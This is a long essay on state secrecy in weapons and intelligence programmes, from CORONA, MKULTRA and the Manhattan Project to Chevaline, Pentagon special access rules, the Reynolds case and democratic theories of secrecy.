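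Some of its supporters then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled the project in favour of a scientific satellite, and the CIA would secretly restart the real work, which became CORONA. After a string of failures, the first film came back from orbit in August 1960, and the satellites later showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared.

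CORONA only partly fits the model. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, before the CIA took over the project, and this made American leaders much keener on satellites. Joseph and Poznansky accept that the period after Sputnik is effectively a separate case. President Eisenhower also knew about CORONA and approved it, so the CIA did not surprise him with finished results. After Sputnik, the Air Force also got money for its own spy satellites, which suggests that a less secretive agency would by then have taken the risk.

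MKULTRA was the CIA's search for methods of mind control, which American officials feared the Soviet Union and China had already mastered. CIA director Allen Dulles authorised it in April 1953 and gave it $300,000 exempt from financial controls. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran it, and his staff gave LSD to people without telling them. In San Francisco, sex workers lured men to a CIA safe house, where staff secretly drugged and watched them. The CIA also experimented on prisoners overseas.

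One victim, an Army employee named Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window in the weeks after CIA staff drugged him. An internal inquiry accused the staff of failing to take reasonable precautions. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticising his "poor judgment", but the letter had no effect on Gottlieb's career, and the experiments went on. Nobody widened the inquiry to the rest of MKULTRA, which looks very much like the behaviour of the manager in the model, who would rather not find out.

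It is harder to show what Dulles knew. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his superiors, and he later destroyed the files on the orders of Richard Helms, by then the CIA's director. Joseph and Poznansky treat the destruction as support for their theory, but it also removed the papers that could best have tested that theory. The case also gives little support to their prediction that a patriotic researcher will stop when an idea fails, because Gottlieb took nearly a decade to conclude that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful.

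A CIA inspector general who reviewed MKULTRA in 1963 recorded two reasons for its secrecy. Disclosure might encourage foreign intelligence services to do similar work, and it might provoke a "serious adverse reaction in US public opinion". An enemy might have learned something from the results, but it would have gained nothing from a rule requiring the CIA to ask its subjects for consent.

Both projects benefited from the same lack of scrutiny, and officials who choose not to ask questions cannot know which kind of project they will get. But they can rule out certain methods in advance. CORONA risked money and reputations, but it did not need unwitting human subjects. An agency could let its staff take risks on unproven machines in secret while requiring outside approval for any experiment on people.

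### Dangerous storage at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalisation can hide a danger from the people closest to it. The Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the kind that explodes, from ordinary uranium. In his talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman, who worked on the project as a young physicist, recalled that even Oak Ridge's senior staff, who knew they were separating uranium, did not know how the bomb would work.

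The problem emerged because Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there from Los Alamos to help, although the Army did not want the two sites to share information. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant, and learned that they meant to handle the enriched material in the same way.

The Army had worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, and knew that the plant would never hold that much at once. It did not realise that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman estimated that a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction in water. The reaction would release a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, though it would not destroy a city.

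Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be in one place. When Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, he found that things were even worse than Segrè had thought. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, for instance, but had missed those on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

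A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained. The colonel agreed after five minutes. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up dangerously.

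Feynman told this story about thirty years later, as a comic tale with himself as the hero, so he may have embellished some of the details. But a biography from the Nuclear Museum confirms that he helped the engineers at Oak Ridge calculate how to store material safely.

The facts the staff lacked would have been of little use to Germany, because physicists had known since the 1930s that water slows neutrons. The Army was keeping the plant's purpose secret, which a worker might have guessed from a lecture on chain reactions. Its fear of spies was reasonable. George Koval, a soldier who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, was working for Soviet military intelligence, and his safety job gave him access to much of the site.

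### Did compartmentalisation slow the work?

General Groves thought compartmentalisation made people more efficient as well as more discreet, because it kept them from being distracted by other people's problems. The Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) sums up the rule for most staff as "Stick to your knitting!" At Los Alamos, however, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where the leading scientists could discuss each other's work, and Groves had to accept this.

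Feynman recalls that the Army sent young soldiers with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run calculating machines, and that nobody told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on. Once they knew, they started working at night and inventing better methods, and they solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

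The lecture was not the only reason the work improved. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor, Stanley Frankel, who had become so fascinated by the machines that he neglected the work to print mathematical tables nobody needed. Frankel knew what the project was for, so his case gives some support to Groves's worry about distraction. The group also began to run several problems at once. But the soldiers devised some of the improvements themselves, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without knowing what the numbers meant.

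Openness at Los Alamos also benefited Klaus Fuchs, a scientist there who was spying for the Soviet Union. Stricter compartmentalisation might have left him with less to pass on, but it might also have delayed the bomb.

The Soviet Union divided up its biological weapons programme for much longer, partly because the programme broke a treaty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that gathering the necessary information and expertise is not enough to produce a biological weapon. Germs are alive and behave unpredictably, so scientists depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which they usually acquire by working beside someone for months. She explained in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that a covert programme has to put barriers between its people to avoid detection, which obstructs the contact through which they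 learn.

One of her examples is Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s. It recruited excellent virologists, but they took about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced scientists at another institute. She thinks they would have needed much longer without that help. This suggests that the programme made progress partly by letting people cross its internal barriers.

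Some information crossed those barriers without permission. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that even managers in Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian part of the programme, were not cleared to know about high-level decisions on biological warfare, but heard about some of these decisions from military scientists during joint work or in relaxed moments.

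Secrecy may also have made the research less reliable. In a later book, discussed by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that Soviet scientists concentrated on following correct procedures and sometimes faked their results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames secrecy, rigid central planning, shortages and political interference. These causes are difficult to separate because they were all present in the same institutes.

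The difficulty of the subject also explains some of the delay. American scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to understand their germs well enough to use them as weapons, even with colleagues from leading universities. The Soviet programme also succeeded by some measures. Eden and colleagues cite a report that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, called the programme "more successful than the Kremlin had ever dared to hope".

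Alibek had reason to make his old work sound formidable, but he and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may also have been judging different things. The Soviet Union became good at producing known germs in bulk, while its work on genetically engineered ones apparently remained exploratory. Compartmentalisation may harm production less than research, because production workers can follow a set procedure that researchers still have to work out. But even in production, somebody has to understand how the separate steps affect one another, as Oak Ridge showed.

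### Patients who did not know

Secrecy occasionally made outsiders safer. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, recalled in a Nuclear Museum interview that the project put its plutonium reactors elsewhere because traces of radioactivity would have reached the city of Knoxville and given the secret away. The reactors went to Hanford, a thinly populated area in Washington State.

But secrecy also allowed programmes to harm outsiders without telling them. Governments usually cited national security, so a useful question in each case is whether an enemy could have used the information.

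Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American bomb project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body excretes it, so that they could use a worker's urine to estimate how much he had absorbed. This was a sensible aim, and the knowledge might have protected thousands of workers. But the patients could not benefit from the injections, and with one possible exception there is no sign that anyone told them the purpose. The doctors believed that most of the patients would soon die anyway, though some lived for decades.

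In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate this and similar research. The committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body, and probably harmed nobody. But the committee found that researchers had often failed to get consent, and that officials had sometimes kept experiments secret to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

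The clearest evidence of that motive is a memorandum of 17 April 1947 by Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had taken over the bomb programme. He did not mention the Soviet Union when he instructed staff to withhold, and classify as secret, any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

During the war the government had a better reason for silence, because the word "plutonium" was classified. That reason lapsed with the Smyth Report, and doctors injected some of the patients after that. A rival might have found the measurements useful for protecting its own workers, but it did not need them to build a bomb. The government could also have told the patients what had happened to them without publishing any measurements.

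The committee recommended that the government apologise and pay compensation where officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability and so prevented people from pursuing a complaint. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 of the subjects, almost all of whom were dead. The government had a similar conflict of interest in the Reynolds case of 1953, when it refused to show an accident report to widows who were suing it.

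### Radioactive iodine at Hanford

On the night of 2 December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive gas in an experiment known as the Green Run. After the first Soviet bomb test that August, the US Air Force wanted to know whether its instruments could detect a distant plutonium plant. Plants normally stored used reactor fuel for about three months before dissolving it, to let the most radioactive substances decay. The Green Run used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days.

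The main danger was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. If the fuel had been left until it was 90 days old, the iodine would have halved about nine more times, to roughly one six-hundredth of the amount. The experiment released about 8,000 curies of it, hundreds of times as much as escaped in the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. The weather then changed, and more of the iodine settled on nearby land than the planners had expected.

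This secret would have helped an enemy. If the Soviet Union had known what the Air Force was looking for, it could have stored its fuel for longer or filtered its gases better. A public warning would have given away at least part of the secret. It also might not have protected people very well, because scientists probably did not yet realise how much iodine children would absorb from the milk of cows that had grazed on contaminated grass.

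These arguments no longer held by the end of the 1950s. Scientists by then understood the danger of contaminated milk, and officials could have advised families to have their children's thyroids checked without describing any detector. The public learned of the Green Run only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of Hanford's records after pressure from local people and journalists.

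The records also showed that Hanford's ordinary operations in the 1940s had released far more iodine than the Green Run, which made up only about 1% of the total. A large government study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, although doses are difficult to estimate after forty years. Secrecy was harder to justify for the routine releases than for the experiment. An enemy might have used them to estimate how much plutonium Hanford was making, but only if officials published precise figures, and people living downwind did not need such precision to know they were at risk.

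### Accidents at Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union made its plutonium at a secret plant in the Urals, near the town of Kyshtym. On 29 September 1957 the cooling system of a tank of radioactive waste failed, and the tank exploded, releasing about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the plant, but about a tenth drifted north-east over an area where some 270,000 people lived.

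The authorities moved about 1,100 people out of the worst-hit villages within ten days. Nearly 10,000 others waited between eight months and almost two years before they had to leave, and officials did not tell them the real reason. Nobody knows how many people became ill or died as a result. Local doctors could not record radiation as a cause of illness, and many people did not know they had been exposed to it.

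The Soviet Union did not admit the explosion until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, had described it in a magazine article in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority had dismissed his account as rubbish. Documents released in 1977 showed that the CIA had received reports of the accident long before. Critics suspected that the agency had kept quiet to avoid alarming Americans about their own nuclear industry, though the documents do not prove this.

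The plant's location was a legitimate military secret in 1957, since American bombers might have attacked it in a war. But villagers did not need to know what the plant made in order to avoid contaminated food. After the CIA learned of the accident, the people who still did not know about it were mostly those living with its effects.

Soviet officials had known for decades that secret biological research could endanger a city. According to Zilinskas, the deputy director of a military institute unknowingly infected himself with plague in 1937 while developing a vaccine, then travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died. The health authorities quickly stopped the disease from spreading further, and the government moved the institute to an island in a lake.

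On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory working with anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, accidentally released a cloud of spores. The authorities blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, preserved samples and notes from their autopsies.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, went to the city with colleagues after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 1994 *Science* article, they identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Nearly all of the patients had lived, worked or been present in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. The spores may have weighed less than a gram in total.

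People probably died because of the false story about meat, though it is impossible to say how many. Antibiotics can often save people who have inhaled anthrax if they take them before they feel ill, and some patients fell ill only several weeks after the leak. The authorities eventually handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but a warning on the first day would have let doctors start at once and concentrate on the people downwind. Meanwhile, families worried about meat were guarding against the wrong danger.

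A truthful announcement would have revealed to the United States that the Soviet Union was breaking its promise not to develop biological weapons. This would have been extremely embarrassing, but it would not have helped anyone attack the country or copy its weapons. The Soviet leadership hid evidence of a violation and harmed its own citizens by doing so.

### Compensation near the Trinity site

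The United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in New Mexico in July 1945 without warning or evacuating the people who lived nearby, some of them within about 20 miles. Afterwards the Army announced that an ammunition store had blown up. Fallout landed on ranches where families drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own cows.

Surprising Japan was a strong military reason for this silence, but only for the three weeks until Truman announced the bomb. By then about five-sixths of the iodine-131 had decayed, so an honest explanation would have come too late to prevent much of the exposure, but people could still have seen a doctor, and scientists could have measured the doses while there was time. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, but it had to reconstruct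 the doses from sparse measurements and old people's memories of what they had eaten.

Congress created a compensation scheme for fallout victims in 1990. It covered people who had lived downwind of the later test site in Nevada, but not those near Trinity. The scheme expired in 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it and extended it to New Mexico. People who lived in the state for at least a year during atmospheric testing, and later developed one of the listed cancers, can claim $100,000. Relatives can claim for some of those who have died. Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused the illness, which hardly any of them could do because nobody measured their exposure in 1945.

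## How secrecy removes legislatures, courts and voters from decisions

In 2025 Congress agreed to compensate people for the effects of an atomic bomb that most of its members in 1945 did not know they were funding. Hiding the bomb from them took deliberate effort, because a legislature controls a weapons programme mainly through its budget, and officials have to ask for the money. Courts and voters are easier to exclude, because a court can rule only on the evidence presented to it and voters may not know there was a decision to make.

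### Funding the Manhattan Project

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to decide whether the United States should go beyond research and build an atomic bomb. He put the total cost at $400 million, of which $315 million would be new money. *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), his report to the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, recommended that Roosevelt include this sum in his estimates to Congress early the next year.

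Vannevar Bush did not want Congress to know that the money was for an atomic bomb. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, quotes his letter to Roosevelt of 16 December, which warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush suggested that Roosevelt ask for money to spend at his own discretion. According to the copy of the letter at the National Security Archive, Bush also wanted the army's engineers to start signing contracts at once, and to commit the government to liabilities whose size and duration nobody could yet estimate.

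Bush avoided the committee partly because he expected Congress to leak, which would have alerted Germany. Wellerstein found in Bush's other correspondence that he also doubted whether any appropriations committee would see the bomb as a worthwhile gamble rather than science fiction. In an interview reported in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein argues that Congress threatened the project more than the Germans, the Japanese or the Soviets did, because it could have cut off the money.

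Secrecy to prevent leaks is ordinary in wartime, but secrecy to stop Congress from refusing to fund the bomb is harder to defend, since the US Constitution gives Congress the power to refuse. Vannevar Bush was probably right that a committee would have hesitated. But its doubts would have been reasonable, because in 1942 nobody knew whether the bomb would work in time to affect the war.

General Groves later explained how the army hid the money. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, he gave the example of officials raising a $50 million item to $55 million after agreeing privately that the extra $5 million would go to the bomb. Some early funds came from an account for speeding up military procurement, and some from a surplus in the construction budget. When the army moved money between accounts, the committee's leaders told other members not to ask questions. Groves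 also recalled that a chairman offered him an extra billion dollars for army construction because the committee trusted him not to waste it. He thought, but was not certain, that some of this surplus had helped to start the Manhattan Project.

By 1944 the project needed more money than officials could hide in this way. Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, asked the leaders of the House of Representatives for the money, and Stimson and Bush later asked a few senators. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, and officials had asked them to discourage debate. Edmondson read the record of the floor debates and found no real discussion of the bill's contents. In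 the committee hearings, members argued about matters such as the training of air force cadets.

Congress had some say, since its leaders knew about the bomb and agreed to pay for it, but they were badly placed to judge the request. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting, and Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, had never heard of Bush. Officials summoned one senator by telephone an hour beforehand and told him not to let his staff know where he was going. None of these men could ask an independent physicist whether the bomb would work, so they had to rely on the reputations of the people requesting the money. Stimson seems to have understood this, because he wrote in his diary that he was disappointed Marshall could not come to the Senate meeting.

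### Truman and Engel

Two legislators outside this group came close to finding out. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading a committee that investigated waste in the war effort, asked about the project's unexplained spending. Stimson asked Truman to trust him, and Truman dropped the matter. But Truman had learned roughly what the project was for and, as Wellerstein notes, told a constituent, so Groves was not quite right when he later said that Truman knew nothing about it until he became president. Truman's disclosure gives some support to Bush's fear of leaks. It also suggests a weakness in Bush's solution, because a legislator who works out a secret himself has never promised to keep it.

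Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites, became suspicious when the army would not let him into Oak Ridge. He threatened to denounce the project's waste in a speech to the House. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), Groves recalls that he and Stimson spent much of an afternoon drafting a reply. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, dealt with Engel in person and wrote in a memo the following year that he had persuaded him to give up the visit, "at least for the time being" (Patterson, 1945). The War Department had also refused to let a committee visit the plutonium plant at Hanford.

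Engel and several colleagues finally toured Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Groves wrote that they were impressed enough to ask whether the site needed more money. Edmondson warns that Groves's stories should be treated with some caution, and she found no record of what Engel thought. By then the army had built the plants and spent most of the money, so the visitors were too late to influence the main decision.

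The final cost was about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate. Wellerstein argues that secrecy masked the overrun, since nobody outside the project could object as the total rose. Secrecy may not have caused the overrun, because nobody had built such factories before, and military projects that Congress can see also go far over budget. If Bush had gone to Congress openly in 1942, he would have had to return when the estimate doubled and explain why the bomb was still worth the money. Instead, the project's own managers decided whether to continue.

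The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes the Manhattan Project as a template for later secret programmes, which copied its hidden funding and its minimal notice to Congress. The figure in the title is the number of investigations the project's security staff opened into unauthorised disclosures. Information evidently leaked even though nearly all of Congress was kept unaware of the project.

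### British bomb spending and Chevaline

Clement Attlee's government hid the cost of the first British bomb from Parliament with little trouble, even though British ministers sit in Parliament and must answer questions there. Secrecy also shut out critics inside the government. In January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers decided to build the bomb without consulting the full cabinet. Attlee left out the two ministers responsible for the economy, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who had objected to the cost of an earlier atomic proposal.

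After the government announced the bomb project in May 1948, it was a shallow secret, meaning that MPs knew it existed but not its details. Attlee's defence minister refused to give any details, and although MPs could still have asked what the project cost, few did. When Winston Churchill returned to power in 1951, he was astonished to find that Attlee had spent nearly £100 million on it without Parliament noticing. Publishing the total would have revealed very little to the Soviet Union, which already knew from its spies and the announcement that Britain wanted a bomb.

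Later British governments hid more, and for longer, with the Chevaline programme. It added decoys to the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines and hardened their warheads against nuclear explosions, so that the warheads could get past the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government began the work in the early 1970s, and the Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it. A few senior ministers handled it and told most of their colleagues little. Parliament learned of it only in January 1980, when Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, announced it and put the cost at about £1 billion. The first estimate had been £175 million, though inflation accounted for a good part of the increase.

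The government had good reason to keep the design of the decoys secret, because the Soviet Union could have used it to tell decoys from real warheads. But Pym revealed the programme's existence and cost two years before the missiles entered service, and Britain still deployed them. Ministers could presumably have given Parliament the same facts earlier. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, complained in 1982 that they had not.

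Voters had also taken part in three general elections without knowing about Chevaline. Labour's manifesto for the second, in October 1974, renounced a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. The party's leaders could argue that Chevaline merely improved an old missile. Voters who opposed nuclear weapons might have disagreed, but they could not take the programme into account when they voted.

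### What the Pentagon must tell Congress now

American law now gives Congress far more information than it had in 1944. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, enacted in December 1987, bars the defense secretary from starting a special access programme until 30 days after he has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber and the appropriations subcommittees on defence. For each new programme he must justify the special status, estimate the total cost, and identify any existing programme with similar technology or a similar mission. A yearly report must give each programme's past spending, expected future costs and main milestones.

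But the secretary may leave information out of these reports if he decides that including it would harm national security. The programme is then "waived", and only the committees' most senior members get the information and his reasons for leaving it out. He must decide case by case, and he can't waive the 30-day wait. The head of the agency that builds nuclear warheads can waive the wait as well, under a separate part of the U.S. Code.

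According to an official note to the statute, a 2016 law ended the duty to submit the yearly reports, effective at the end of 2021. Yet the duty still appeared in the text of the section, *Special access programs* in the U.S. Code, when a commercial website last checked it in August 2026. The Pentagon's 2024 rules also still direct officials to prepare reports for Congress. The ban on starting a programme without notice does not depend on the yearly reports.

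The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out who in Congress may see what.

| Person | Ordinary special access programmes | Waived programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and ranking member of a defence committee | Yes | Yes |
| Other members of the committee | Yes | Only if the defense secretary or deputy approves |
| Committee staff | One person per party may see them all | The staff directors and one security manager |
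| Members of Congress on other committees | Sometimes, after the Pentagon consults the committee's leaders | Only if the defense secretary or deputy approves |
| Personal staff of a member | No | No |

The intelligence committees have similar access, but only to programmes that the Pentagon classes as intelligence work. Members of Congress do not have to pass a security check for this access. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an Air Force instruction under which they receive clearance automatically on election.

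Few legislators with access to secret programmes have the time or the help to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counted $89.9 billion in requests for "classified programs" in the 2025 defence budget, or 10.6% of the total, and warned that the real figure may be higher. Only part of this pays for special access programmes, but one staff member per party still cannot examine many complicated weapons in much depth. A busy senator who may not bring in a personal aide has to rely on that staff member's judgement. Congress can also ask its auditors at the Government Accountability Office to examine a specific project, but the Pentagon controls the auditors' access too.

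### The Reynolds case

A court can force a government to produce documents, but in the United States the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if releasing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953.

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, telling the court that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge offered to read the report in private. When the government would not let him, he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

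The Supreme Court overturned the decision by six votes to three without looking at the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson accepted that judges must not simply hand control of evidence to officials. But he thought forcing the government to show a document to the judge might expose the secret it wanted to protect. If the circumstances showed a "reasonable danger" to national security, he held, the judge should not insist on seeing the document. Vinson thought the widows could probably manage without the report because the government had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

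Judith Loether, whose father died in the crash, found the declassified report through the internet in 2000. It mentioned that the aircraft was carrying secret equipment but did not describe how the equipment worked. It also contained evidence the widows had needed to prove negligence, showing that the Air Force had failed to make modifications meant to prevent engine fires and that the civilians had not received proper instructions on how to escape.

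The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that officials might honestly have feared that the report would reveal something about how the B-29 worked. That argument is possible but weak, because the Soviet Union had captured several B-29s during the war and had shown its own copy in public a year before the crash. A judge who read the report in 1950 could at least have asked what an enemy would learn from it.

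### What the privilege now allows

To invoke the privilege, the head of a department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should question the claim, but once the judge accepts that the secret is genuine, the privilege applies however great the need. Some judges read the evidence in private before deciding, though *Reynolds* lets them decide without reading it.

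The state secrets privilege can remove a document from a case and let the case continue. But judges may also dismiss a lawsuit if the plaintiff cannot prove it, or the defendant cannot answer it, without the secret. In the 1990s, former workers at Area 51, a secret air base in Nevada, alleged that the Air Force had burned hazardous waste in open pits and made them ill. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims in 1998 because any trial risked revealing what the base did. The court did not decide whether the burning was legal or harmful.

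Secrecy can stop courts from enforcing a government's legal duties even without this privilege. Campaigners in Hawaii wanted the US Navy to publish a study of the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons at a new depot. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store them there. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy did not have to publish a study, and that no court could check whether it had considered the risks as the law required.

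In 2022 the Court extended the same caution to facts already widely known. It allowed the government to refuse to confirm that the CIA had held a prisoner in Poland, although European judges and a former Polish president had discussed the site publicly. The majority reasoned that official confirmation could still damage relations with foreign intelligence services. This may be true, but it means the law can protect a secret long after an enemy has learned it.

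Judges have a legitimate reason to defer to officials, since they know little about weapons and a mistaken disclosure could get people killed. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against using the state secrets privilege to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, and required the attorney general to approve each claim. But this leaves the executive branch to check its own claims, and the claim in *Reynolds* had also come from a senior official, the head of the Air Force.

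### Voters and the democratic argument

Political theorists have argued that building weapons in secret takes away a decision that belongs to citizens. The argument has four premises:

1. A government needs its citizens' authority for decisions that may cost many of them their lives, or involve killing others in their name.
2. Citizens give or withdraw this authority by judging what the government does, mainly at elections.
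3. They cannot judge a decision if they do not know that the government has made it.
4. A secret weapons programme can hide the decision until it is too late to reverse.

If all four are true, a government that builds a weapon this way acts without its citizens' authority, whether or not the weapon was a good idea.

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl defended ordinary citizens' authority over nuclear weapons against what he called guardianship, the belief that a small group with superior knowledge should rule. Dahl accepted that experts understand warheads better than voters do. But deciding whether to threaten millions of people, or how much danger to accept in return for safety, also takes moral judgement, and he saw no reason to think that generals or physicists had more of it than anyone else. He distinguished between delegating a decision,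 which lets citizens take it back, and giving it up for good. He thought Americans had come close to giving up control over nuclear strategy without ever having chosen to.

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, makes the stronger claim in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy even when everyone knows about them. The US Constitution requires Congress to declare war, and older wars also needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, who could refuse to fight. A president can launch nuclear missiles without either. Her argument is against the weapons themselves, since publishing every budget and blueprint would not restore these checks. It would also count against conventional forces, because presidents have fought several large conventional wars since Congress last formally declared war in 1942. But secrecy makes the loss of control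 she describes easier, because legislators and soldiers cannot object to a weapon they don't know exists.

Secrecy can matter in elections even though most voters know little about the weapons in the published budget. Voters do not have to study the budget themselves if opposition politicians, journalists and campaign groups can do it and raise the alarm. The B-29 families needed only one person to find the report. In Britain, the government's silence about Chevaline kept the issue from people who would have campaigned on it.

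Citizens can decide whether they want a bomb without knowing how to make one, so the government does not have to publish its designs. They do need to know roughly what it is building, why, and at what cost. A shallow secret, whose existence is known but whose details are not, may leave them knowing enough to object.

### Consenting to secrecy in advance

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, pointed out that citizens may want policies that work only if the government hides them. Americans in 1942 would probably have voted for a secret race against Hitler to build the bomb, but holding the vote would have revealed the secret. This is a difficulty for the view that democracy forbids secrecy, because an absolute rule of openness would stop citizens from getting something they had good reason to want.

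Thompson argues that citizens can debate the rules for keeping secrets even when they cannot debate the secrets themselves. A government may hide a particular policy if it has publicly justified its decision to hide policies of that kind and the public can challenge that decision. Citizens would then consent in advance to secrecy under conditions they have approved, such as supervision by elected representatives who have access to the secret. Similarly, a patient can agree to join a drug trial without knowing which pill she will get.

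The Manhattan Project fails this test, because no public rule in 1942 allowed a president to build a new weapon and tell only the legislators he chose. Chevaline also fails. The American law on special access programmes does much better, because Congress passed it openly and voters can demand that Congress change it. Anyone can read the law and learn that waived programmes may exist. But it does not require the Pentagon to publish how many programmes it has waived, so voters have agreed to an exception without knowing whether officials use it rarely or routinely.

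Rahul Sagar, a political scientist, doubts that cleared representatives can oversee secret programmes at all. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that overseers depend on the people they oversee for information. A committee that does not know about a problem cannot ask for the documents that would reveal it. Voters cannot tell whether the committee is asking hard questions, because its hearings are secret too, so they have to trust the overseers much as they would otherwise have had to trust the officials.

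The Pentagon's rules show how Congress depends on it for information about secret programmes. Under the Department of Defense policy on special access programmes, employees must tell the department's central office when they brief anyone in Congress on a programme. Contractors may not give Congress such material without the office's approval. These rules prevent careless handling of secrets, but they also mean that an engineer at a weapons company who thinks a project is failing needs the Pentagon's approval to show Congress the evidence.

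Congress has tried to protect its access. The Pentagon also runs programmes under lighter controls, called alternative compensatory control measures, which Congress brought under similar reporting rules in 2016. In 2021 Congress banned any action by the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence that would limit the defence committees' access to classified programmes, according to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. The ban suggests that legislators did not feel sure of that access. It helps when a committee knows that something is missing, but not when nobody has mentioned the programme.

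Leaks can get around the official channels, but Sagar points out that a leaker answers to nobody. Voters did not choose him and cannot remove him, and if he stays anonymous they cannot judge his motives. Speaker Rayburn once saw a congressman who knew about the bomb talking to a reporter and looking guilty. According to Edmondson, Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the story never appeared. If it had, the congressman and the reporter would have made a decision on their own that affected the whole country and perhaps the outcome of the war.

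Sagar thinks a person may be justified in revealing a secret if it exposes wrongdoing, the evidence is strong, and the disclosure is limited and does not put the public in disproportionate danger. He also wants leakers to identify themselves so that others can judge them. Few people will do this if it means prison, and Sagar accepts that a democracy often has to rely on leaks that do not meet his standards.

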